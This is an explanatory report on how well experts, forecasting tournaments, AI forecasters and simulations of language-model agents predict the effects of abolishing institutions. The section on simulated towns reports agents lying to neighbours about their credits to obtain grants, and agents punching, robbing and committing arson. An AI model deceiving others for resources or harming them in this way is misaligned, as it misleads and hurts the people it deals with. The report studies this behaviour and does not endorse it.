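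The economists didn't foresee how the airlines would reorganise. Under regulation, airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed by running frequent flights with many empty seats. This suggested that free competition would make flights cheaper but less frequent. Instead, airlines began to route passengers through large hub airports, which let them fill planes and still offer many travellers more departures. Some economists had also thought that the threat of a new competitor would be enough to keep fares low on a route with a single airline. In practice, fares depended a good deal on how many airlines flew the route.

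Forecasters did worse when the United States abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) in 1996. AFDC had guaranteed cash to eligible poor families. Congress replaced it with fixed grants to the states, work requirements and a time limit on support. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, forecast that the welfare bill as a whole would push 2.6 million people into poverty, including 1.1 million children. Over the next four years, the official child poverty rate fell from 20.5% to 16.2%, and the number of poor children fell by about 2.9 million.

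The fall in child poverty doesn't by itself refute the forecast, which compared the new law with the old one, not 1996 with 2000. Unemployment fell to 4% in those years, and tax credits for working parents had recently become more generous. The forecast would still be exactly right if the number of poor children would have fallen by 4 million under AFDC. That would have put the child poverty rate just under 15%, close to the record low of 14% in 1969, which is possible but a lot to assume. The test is also imperfect because the institute counted food stamps and tax credits as income, and the official poverty rate leaves them out.

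The institute had allowed for changes in behaviour by assuming that two-thirds of long-term recipients would find jobs. It could not know how strong the economy would be, or that Congress would restore some benefits to immigrants the following year. The boom years also don't settle whether the abolition did harm, because families need a safety net most in a recession. When unemployment doubled after 2007, the number receiving cash from the new programme rose only modestly.

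### What forecasters could and could not see

Economists got the direction right in four of these five cases. Spain's indirect taxes raised more revenue, North American trade grew, air fares fell, and Brexit very probably made Britain poorer. AFDC is the likely exception. Random guesses would get the direction right half the time, but the Spanish team got it right while contradicting the ministry that supported it. Some totals were also roughly right. The forecast of Spanish revenue was about 40% too high, and the average Brexit forecast was probably within a factor of two. But totals weren't reliably easier to forecast, since the NAFTA models got total trade badly wrong.

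Dates and details were much harder to predict. The models failed to predict which industries would grow, and the Treasury expected a recession in the wrong years. The worst failures involved things that did not exist, or barely existed, when the forecasters collected their data, such as hub airports and Canadian exports to Mexico of hundreds of products. This is a serious problem for anyone predicting the effects of removing an institution, because those effects depend largely on what replaces it.

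Some forecasts also depended on conditions that were not met. The economist Patrick Minford predicted in 2016 that Brexit would make Britain about 4% richer if it dropped all its tariffs. Britain kept many of them, so his prediction remains untested. The Urban Institute's forecast had a milder form of this problem because Congress amended the law. A model can estimate the effects of a given set of rules, but forecasters have little more than unaided judgement to predict which rules politicians will adopt and keep.

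Economists predicting the effects of abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board had an unusual advantage. The board had no power over flights within a single state, so they could study airlines in California and Texas that already set their own fares. These airlines charged about half as much as regulated airlines did over similar distances. They had also operated this way for years, which made them better evidence than a police strike in its second day. Few institutions leave part of a country outside their control for long enough to allow such a comparison.

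## How well people forecast the effects of a change never tried before

Governments that want to abolish an institution can rarely study a region that already does without it, as economists could with California's airlines, so they usually ask knowledgeable people what they expect. Psychologists have scored such judgements since the 1980s, but mostly for events such as wars and changes of leader. Scored forecasts of the effects of a deliberate change are newer and much scarcer.

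### Experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study in 2005. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say the forecasts were better than chance, and reject the common claim that the study proved experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and everyone's accuracy fell as the events became more distant.

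The forecasts in the 2005 study covered at most the next five years. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked a few dozen people which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he added a question about which borders would change. The last of these forecasts could not be scored until 2022. The researchers scored them with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

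| Average Brier score | Experts | Non-experts | Error added per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Changed borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Extending forecasts from 5 to 25 years added about 0.04 to the error on nuclear weapons and 0.10 to the error on borders. Subject expertise made forecasts more accurate for nuclear weapons but not for borders. This is discouraging for predicting the effects of removing institutions, because abolishing an institution is more like a state losing territory than a state testing a bomb. Forecasters with and without expertise still beat a rule that gave every border the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in 1997.

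The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were proliferation experts, people spent about a minute on each country, and the scale made them round anything under 10% to zero or 10%. The forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period grew. If a border has a 20% chance of changing in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people whose shortest-range estimate was 10% or more gave lower long-range estimates than this formula implies.

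Later tournaments showed that forecasters can improve. Starting in 2011, IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, had five university teams compete to predict world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, trained its volunteers, put them in teams, weighted their answers and moved the best into elite groups of "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a large gain, but reforms last much longer than 300 days. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said tournaments were still "at least two-thirds short" of guiding policy with precision.

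### Predicting what an experiment will find

Economists have run a more direct test, in which experts predict the effect of a change before a trial measures it. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid people to press two keys repeatedly and varied the reward. Some earned a cent for every hundred presses, some earned money for a charity, and some were only told how well others had done. Academics forecast the results of 15 such treatments. Their average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate than the others, so a government that wants such forecasts should average many of them rather than rely on the most eminent expert.

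Academics did worse when asked how far results would carry over. DellaVigna and Pope later changed the participants and the task, and Chicago Booth's *Why Experts Are Often Bad at Predicting Test Results* reports that the findings stayed similar. Experts had expected the participants' backgrounds to matter more than they did.

*RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, analyzed 126 trials, covering 23 million people, in which two American "nudge units" tested small changes to government communications, such as rewording a letter. The changes raised take-up of what was offered by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in similar trials published in academic journals. Most forecasters overestimated the effect in the government trials, but practitioners who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right. The others were misled by the published trials,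 which overstate typical effects because striking results are easier to publish. People who have learned about abolished institutions from famous cases have the same problem, and they lack the practitioners' experience to correct it.

These are all marginal effects. Rewording a letter doesn't remove the office that sends it, and an economist who has read hundreds of papers on incentives has already seen treatments similar to all of these. Language models can now make such predictions too, but the experiments, such as a keyboard task, still don't resemble the abolition of a police force.

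### Worlds that can be rerun

Nobody can observe a real counterfactual, so in 2017 IARPA launched a programme called FOCUS that scored people's predictions about simulated history. According to IARPA, hundreds of people predicted how complex simulations would have gone if some actor had done something else on a given date. The researchers can check a prediction by going back to that date, changing the one action and running the simulation again many times. If a city falls in 62 of 100 reruns, the right answer is about 62%, and a prediction of 10% was much too low.

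IARPA's summary describes this method but gives no scores. The clearest figures come from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) saved games at turn 60, switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and asked language models what would follow. This directly scores forecasts of P(Y | do(X)), the probability of an outcome given a deliberate change. For numerical forecasts of unedited games, the average error was nearly five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. Ten people, too few to say much about human skill, also tried the numerical questions, and their pooled answers were hardly better than spreading the probability evenly over every possible range.

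Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested how well models predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. They scored size as

C = 1 − (sum of errors)/(sum of true effects)

where both sums ignore signs. If an edit really adds 10 points to a civilisation's score and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and C is −0.5. Predicting no effect at all always scores 0. Most of the eleven models guessed the direction better than chance, yet on size every one of them scored below zero in the main setting, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to about −0.65. They would have done better to say that nothing would change. Many reacted about as strongly to sham edits, which changed nothing important, as to real ones.

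One system scored above zero. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 when it had analysis tools and a manual of the game's rules and of regularities from 447 other worlds, up from −0.60 without them. So part of the trouble was ignorance of how this kind of world responds, and hundreds of past cases helped. Forecasters have no comparable set of cases for a change such as abolishing a police force. Real people also adapt more inventively than Freeciv's players, which follow fixed rules, so forecasting changes to real institutions is probably harder.

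### AI forecasters and the best humans

By late 2026, AI systems had caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. In October 2025, the best model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus said its professional forecasters were still ahead (Metaculus, 2026). By July, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

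The human forecasts in the July comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts for this statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas teams that argue and revise do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which looks more like copying than judgement. The objection about how the superforecasters worked applies only partly to the Metaculus Cup, since its human entrants competed live, though they weren't necessarily the world's best.

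Someone thinking of abolishing an institution faces a more serious limit, because they need a conditional forecast of what would happen if it were gone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the systems had improved by 2026 but still trailed top superforecasters. Nobody has had time to test them over several years.

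There is also some evidence that more capable AI models can make worse forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made better numerical forecasts 30 turns ahead in the strategy game Freeciv (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones 210 turns ahead (−0.42). The better models detected fast growth sooner and extended it further, so their errors were larger when the growth ended. The same pattern appeared with house prices before 2006 and with measles epidemics. One model was asked to continue a series that was in fact Brazilian inflation in the 1980s. Its response mentioned that a currency reform might end the trend but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. Scoring the forecasts as yes-or-no questions hid the problem. Abolishing an institution deliberately breaks a trend, so this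 weakness matters more here than a model's ranking in a forecasting tournament.

### Why abolition is harder to forecast than an election

A trained forecaster starts from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event occurred. An election has dozens of similar past cases. Someone forecasting the effects of abolishing a police force has to choose between Ceará, where homicides more than doubled during a police strike; Finland, where crime rose a little; and Newark, where a permanent cut was followed by more offences. The data don't show which comparison is right, and the choice largely determines the forecast.

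Forecasters also get almost no feedback, because the condition usually never comes true. Patrick Minford, for example, forecast the effects of a Brexit without tariffs, which never happened. Estimates of how many such changes will happen, and so how many forecasts can be scored, also differ. The economist Robin Hanson listed 32 big institutional changes that might happen by 2075. Overcoming Bias' *Big Institution Changes by 2075* reports a median estimate from seven language models that 12 would happen, and a poll result of a 74% chance that seven or fewer would. Discussion doesn't replace feedback either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters argue for four months about unprecedented threats to humanity and paid them to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views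 much.

Specialists may also have trouble foreseeing the end of what they study. In *What can we (not) know about the future?*, the sociologist Jana Bacevic points out that an expert on a state needs the state to exist, and she argues that this dependence explains why almost nobody who studied Yugoslavia foresaw its violent end. Tetlock's border forecasts loosely fit her idea, since people underestimated change, though this was clear only over five years. But American intelligence analysts did predict in October 1990 that Yugoslavia would break up, so the dependence can't limit experts' foresight very much.

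Bacevic's other case concerns how people respond to forecasts they can read. Early in the Covid pandemic, British officials assumed that the public would not keep to strict rules, and she argues that they ignored how knowledge of the danger might change behaviour. Publicity can make a forecast fail, as in Merton's self-defeating prediction, or make it come true. In the housing-benefit example, landlords evicted 40% of 600 tenants in arrears once they thought they had only a 20% chance of being paid. If the council publishes its forecast of 240 evictions and landlords lower their estimate to 10%, they evict 45% of the tenants, or 270. Publishing the forecast has then caused 30 more evictions, and the forecast will look too low.

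Planners tend to underestimate how long a reorganisation will take and what it will cost. The sociologists Michael Hannan, László Pólos and Glenn Carroll explain this with a formal theory in which a change in one unit of an organisation makes the arrangements in other units unworkable, so those units change too and set off further changes. Planners cannot follow all these changes when there are more links between units than they can work through, or when some units are closed to outsiders. They then begin changes that they would have rejected had they known the cost.

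A simplified calculation (not their own model) shows the size of the effect. Suppose each change forces m further changes on average, with m below 1. The total number of changes, including the first, is then 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m). Planners who see only three-quarters of the links between changes expect a total of 1/(1 − 0.75m).

| Further changes forced by each change (m) | Total the planners expect | Actual total |
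|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 10.0 |

The planners know equally little in every row, but their error is small in a simple organisation and enormous in one whose parts depend heavily on each other. The theory's conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it is an explanation of the overruns, not a measurement of them. It concerns reorganisation, but removing an institution has a similar effect on those that remain. For example, closing the housing-benefit office forces changes at the courts, the homelessness service and the food bank, and the council knows little about how most of them work.

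### An accurate forecast that gives the wrong advice

Even a perfect forecaster can mislead a government that asks the wrong question. Suppose 100 cities each decide whether to abolish their police force, and each city is equally likely to face good or bad economic times. Cities abolish the force 80% of the time when the economy is good and they feel safe, and 20% of the time when it is bad. Crime is low 90% of the time in a good economy and 30% of the time in a bad one, whether or not the city abolishes its force.

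| | Good times | Bad times | Low crime overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police abolished | 36 of 40 cities | 3 of 10 cities | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Police kept | 9 of 10 cities | 12 of 40 cities | 21 of 50 (42%) |

So P(low crime | abolition) is 0.78 and P(low crime | retention) is 0.42, although abolition has no effect on crime. If somebody imposed either policy, the probability of low crime would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The same confounding made housing-benefit offices look harmful in the example of the richer and poorer towns, but here it affects a forecast made before anything has happened.

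Scoring makes this problem worse by penalizing forecasters who answer the causal question, which is the one the government cares about. A forecaster who says 78% gets an average Brier score of 0.172 across the cities that abolish their police, while one who gives the causal answer, 60%, gets 0.204. Lower Brier scores are better, so a tournament would rank the second forecaster below the first.

Hanson has proposed letting prediction markets choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. In this example, traders would buy a contract that pays £1 if crime is low next year, with a refund if the city keeps its police. A second contract would pay on the same terms, with a refund if the city abolishes them. Well-informed traders would pay 78p for the first and 42p for the second, so a city that followed the prices would abolish its police, expecting a 36-point gain in the chance of low crime that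 abolition wouldn't produce. Even if abolition cut that chance by 20 points in good and bad times alike, the first contract would be worth 58p, still more than the second. If abolition had no effect but cities did it mainly in crises, the prices would swap, and abolition would appear to cut the chance of low crime by 36 points.

One remedy is for the city to commit to choosing the option with the higher price and to act as soon as trading closes. The state of the economy can then affect the decision only through the prices. Traders have to believe the commitment, though, and earlier prices may still reflect news they expect before the close.

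A lottery removes the problem entirely. The city announces a 5% chance that a coin toss will decide whether to abolish the police, and the market pays out only if that happens. A coin toss is no more likely to abolish the police in good times than in bad, so both contracts are worth 60p. The market cancels bets the other 95% of the time, which the city can offset by making the stakes 20 times larger. But the city must be willing to accept a one in forty chance of abolishing its police by coin toss. A council might accept those odds for a change to a reminder letter, but they would be reckless for a police force, so the lottery is least usable for the largest changes.

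Forecasters can instead add the missing variable to the question. They then give 90% for good times and 30% for bad times, with or without police, so the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten mentions a company that tries something like this and says no study has shown how well it works. The method fails if the list omits an important variable or includes something that abolition itself changes, such as the number of private guards, because holding that number fixed removes part of the effect. Tests in Freeciv could at least show how often forecasters make these mistakes.

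### One forecast split by what takes over

Forecasters can make an abolition question easier by asking first what would take over the work. Let S stand for the substitute. Then

expected evictions = sum over S of P(S | do(close)) × evictions given closure and S

Suppose the town closes its housing-benefit office, and the council considers these possibilities for the first year. The earlier estimates were 30 if landlords are patient and 240 if they have lost faith. The other figures are invented.

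| What takes over | Probability | Evictions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity handles claims | 50% | 30 | 15 |
| Volunteers help some tenants | 30% | 120 | 36 |
| Nobody | 20% | 240 | 48 |
| Expected total | | | 99 |

To find the input that matters most, the council changes one at a time over a range that it thinks plausible.

| Input changed | Range | Expected evictions |
|---|---|---|
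| Evictions if a charity takes over | 20 to 60 | 94 to 114 |
| Evictions if volunteers help | 80 to 160 | 87 to 111 |
| Evictions if nobody takes over | 150 to 350 | 81 to 121 |
| Probability that a charity takes over | 80% to 20% | 58 to 140 |

(In the last row, the other two possibilities share the remaining probability in the same proportion as before.) The chance that a charity steps in changes the answer about twice as much as any other input. The ranges are judgements, but the ranking would stay the same even if they changed a lot. For evictions under "nobody" to matter as much, the council's estimate of how many tenants landlords would evict would have to range from about 100 to more than 500 of the 600 in arrears.

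The average of 99 evictions is also a poor forecast, since none of the three outcomes is near it. The most likely outcome is 30 evictions, and there is a one-in-five chance of 240.

Past closures may be a poor basis for the 50% estimate, because councils are probably readier to close an office where a strong charity already exists. If charities took over in eight of the last ten towns, the chance in a town picked without regard to its charities could be far lower. This is another case of the conditional trap, and it affects the estimate that matters most. The council can avoid some of the error by asking the local charity whether it has the staff and money to take over, and it can also fund the charity. A grant that raised the probability from 50% to 80% would prevent about 41 evictions on average.

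## Simulated societies of AI agents

The council's forecast depended mainly on whether a charity would take over from the housing-benefit office, and the council could do little more than guess. A researcher could try to improve on that guess by simulating the town, closing the office and seeing what the residents do. Freeciv is too limited for this because its computer-run players follow fixed rules and can't found a charity that the programmers didn't anticipate. In newer simulations, a language model, the technology behind chatbots, decides what each person does.

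### How the simulations work

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate simulation built by the company Emergence AI. A program keeps a record of a whole town, including where each agent is, how much energy and money it has, and what it has said to whom. On each agent's turn, the program uses part of this record to write a prompt giving the agent's name, job and personality, who else is in town, what the agent remembers and needs, and which rules apply. The agent's language model then chooses from more than 120 actions, such as walking to the library, paying a neighbour or attacking someone. The program checks that the action is possible, updates the record and moves on to the next turn. At the end, the researchers count outcomes such as deaths, thefts or new laws.

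The language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. An agent can take an earlier robbery into account only if the program stored it and put it back into the prompt, so the memory design also determines how long a robbery can influence the way an agent treats the robber.

In older agent-based models, researchers wrote the rules for agents' behaviour by hand. The best known is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Mixed neighbourhoods end up segregated. Anyone can read Schelling's rule, change it and see the effect, but his households can only move. An agent driven by a language model might organise a food bank without a rule about food banks. But nobody could find out why by reading its rules, and a different sentence in the prompt might have prevented it.

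With either kind of model, as in the Freeciv tests, a researcher can copy the starting state, remove an institution from one copy and compare the two runs. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Causal* that this removes confounding, but that the resulting "simulator-conditional" estimates hold only for the simulated town.

### Two simulations of life without a government

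*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, put nine agents into something like Hobbes's state of nature. Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and every day it could farm, trade or try to rob another agent. Each had random levels of aggression, greed and strength, and remembered the last 30 actions that involved it. At first the agents robbed each other freely. Later, weaker agents submitted to stronger ones in return for protection, until a single agent ruled and the others lived in peace.

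This closely resembles Hobbes's own story but only weakly supports it. The prompt described a desire for peace, stability and social status as well as survival. Agents could submit to a stronger agent, which is Hobbes's solution, but the design included nothing like Locke's impartial judge. The language model's training data also almost certainly included many summaries of *Leviathan*. Order and disorder were both stable in the repeated game between two neighbours, so it is more useful to study how often each occurs and under what conditions. Dai and colleagues did vary the agents' memory, the size of the group and the wording of the prompt, and found that such settings affected the outcome.

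Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, also left out central authority but got a different society. Their 18 agents, twelve of them in two families, divided up work over 30 rounds. The agents settled into stable jobs, and informal leaders emerged whose proposals the others tended to adopt. Cooperation was mostly within families or between a family and the unattached agents. No king appeared, probably mainly because the designers had built in kinship and a rule for sharing goods, and had given agents no way to rob each other. In each simulation, the order that replaced the state depended heavily on what the designers had left in place.

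### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence World is the best-known recent experiment. In spring 2026 Emergence AI ran five towns of ten agents for up to 15 days. All the towns had the same jobs, starting constitution and permitted actions. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which they earned mainly by persuading the others to vote them a grant. Laws passed with 70% support and could change the constitution or delete an agent.

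The crime totals below come from the company's own post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model driving the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 0 |
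| All four | 352 | 3 | 12 |

A crime here means a successful punch, theft or arson, so burning down the library counts the same as one punch, and failed thefts and lies don't count. Agents in the Claude town told their neighbours that they had no credits and were about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed that they had credits left. Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), is right if only crimes are counted, but the Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions. That comparison is rough, since one lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and agents who live for 15 days have more time to lie than agents who die in four. Agents in the GPT-5-mini town hardly harmed each other but still let themselves die, so a low crime rate is a poor measure of success.

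The prompt was also inconsistent about violence. It described violence as criminal but listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to raise "Influence", one of each agent's four needs. One agent's job description recommended "physical confrontations", and another's included "Take what you can". The crime totals therefore partly measure how each model handled conflicting instructions.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad pattern held, but every figure comes from one run per town, which they considered representative. The crime count for the mixed town is also uncertain, because the company's post gives 352 and the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The company says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

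The evidence that peaceful agents can pick up bad habits from their neighbours is three acts among the 8,168 actions of the two Claude agents in the mixed town. Kade, one of the two, threatened and twice robbed an agent that had twice burned down Kade's home, which looks more like retaliation than a new habit. The Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but one run with three Grok agents can't establish that.

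All five towns started with the same institutions, so comparing them can't show what those institutions achieved. But under the same constitution, a town could be peaceful or die out depending on which agents lived there. This is a reason to distrust any forecast based only on written rules.

### Keeping the agents and changing the rules

To find the effect of an institution, researchers have to do the opposite and vary the rules while the agents stay the same. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, did this with GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated lake that five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round. The fish that remain then double, up to the lake's capacity:

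next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − catch))

With a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 fish a round indefinitely, and the agents need only 35. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56, which supports a catch of 28 a round, enough for four agents. The table shows what happens after that if every agent keeps taking seven fish until none are left.

| Round | Stock with five agents | Catch | Stock with four agents | Catch |
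|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 35 | 56 | 28 |
| 2 | 42 | 35 | 56 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 56 | 28 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 28 |

In half of the main games, the agents could only talk to each other. In the other half, they could also govern themselves by writing laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and previewed its effects for the agents, and the law took effect if a majority voted for it. Rehm ran 40 games per condition, five with each of eight models, and counted a game as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

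| Conditions | Success without self-rule | Success with self-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough fish | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The 22.5-point gain from self-rule under abundance is promising but not firmly established. Rehm matched each self-governing game with a game that had the same model and random seed but no laws. In 12 pairs only the self-governing community succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the one without laws did. If self-rule made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time. Correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made raises that figure to 21%.

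If the gain is real, two formulas from Goyal and colleagues can estimate the effects of adding and removing self-rule. The failure rate is a = 47.5% without self-rule and b = 25% with it. Among communities that failed without self-rule, the share that would have succeeded with it is 1 − b/a, or 47%. Among those that succeeded with self-rule, the share that would have failed without it is 1 − (1 − a)/(1 − b), or 30%, so removing it would have left most of them unharmed. Both formulas assume that self-rule never makes things worse. If it sometimes does, as the three contrary pairs might suggest, these shares are minimums.

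Under fatal scarcity, the agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by expelling a member, but then voted those laws down. Across the self-governing games at all three levels of fish, only 1.6% of expulsion laws passed when the preview named the agent to be expelled. When Rehm put one law to agents in different forms, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the agent and 55% if the expulsion came in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Prompt wording also had a large effect in another test under fatal scarcity, where 91% of agents approved their own expulsion after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after one about self-interest.

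Rehm gave some communities a treasury of 100 fish, which worked better than new powers. Five agents on the shrunken lake are short by at most seven fish a round, or 84 over the whole game, so the treasury could feed everyone if the agents voted to share it. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. Even in this simple world, the power to make laws thus did almost nothing unless the group had enough fish.

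*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested AI agents under different market rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it for 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result is three trades, worth (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120 in total. The agents achieved 88.6% of that total in a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a fixed rule matches them. They achieved 71.5% in a double auction, where they arrive one at a time and can accept or post an offer. They achieved about 66% when one side posted prices, and 56.4% when random pairs bargained.

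These averages hide large differences between models. A forecaster using Chupilkin's figures to predict what would happen if a town abolished its double auction and its traders had to bargain in pairs would reach a different answer for each model.

| Model | Double auction | Bargaining in pairs | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.4% | 54.4% | −26.0 |
| GPT-5 | 89.1% | 57.1% | −32.0 |
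| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 33.2% | −48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.2% | 81.0% | +45.8 |

Three models predict that abolition would do serious harm, while Gemini predicts that it would more than double the gains from trade. Each percentage is based on only ten markets of five rounds, but the gaps are large. Forecasters can choose between these predictions because economists have run auctions with people for decades and expect double auctions to come close to the best possible result. They have no comparable evidence for judging predictions about towns without police.

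### Whether simulated people predict real ones

The best evidence that language models can stand in for people comes from survey experiments, which are much simpler to simulate than a town. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as various kinds of Americans would, with and without the message each experiment tested, and used the difference between the answers as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. It was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have learned about in training.

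Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. GPT-4's predictions tended to be too large. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the archive and found that its raw predictions had only 10% less squared error than a forecast of no effect every time. Rescaling the predictions using the results of the other studies raised the improvement to 66%. GPT-4 was therefore good at telling strong messages from weak ones, but getting the sizes right required results from past experiments, which a forecaster doesn't have for the abolition of courts.

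Predictions also get worse as the task becomes less like a survey. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the 2024 correlations were low for field experiments, which measure people in everyday settings, and for differences between groups such as men and women. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Extra training helps, though less for unfamiliar studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues), training models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments improved predictions by 71% for new conditions in a study the model had partly seen, and by 36% for entirely new studies.

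A simulation's people can give realistic answers, which is what many researchers check, while the simulation still mispredicts the effect of a change. Suppose reading a leaflet raises real people's support for a policy from 50% to 55%. A simulation that gives 52% both with and without the leaflet is close each time but misses the leaflet's effect. One that gives 30% without the leaflet and 35% with it greatly underestimates support but correctly predicts the five-point increase.

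*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found this problem in real data. The study simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. The three language models matched individual answers about as well as a simple statistical model did, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. Across countries, realism and accuracy about effects correlated at only 0.10. Showing the models examples of real answers made their own answers more realistic but made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. These were small, older models, and newer ones may do better.

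Li and Ji's models did worst at predicting what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was just 0.11. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt, so the simulated people acted on their opinions far more than real people do. This is a serious fault when predicting what happens after an institution is removed, because the outcome depends on what people do, such as whether landlords evict tenants and gangs attack.

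Even a correct prediction of an effect may prove little. Shao and colleagues looked at a common test, which a simulation passes if its error is small enough:

|error| + 1.645 × (standard error of the comparison) < margin

Many real effects are close to zero, so always predicting zero also passes often. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 main comparisons in the archive, and predicting zero would have passed on 42 of those 58. The other 16 are evidence for the simulation, since a model that ignored the messages would be expected to get only one or two such passes. In a separate test with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, simulated people were told how many of their fellow citizens support action on climate change. Their beliefs about what others think moved by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people.

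### Why removal is the hardest test

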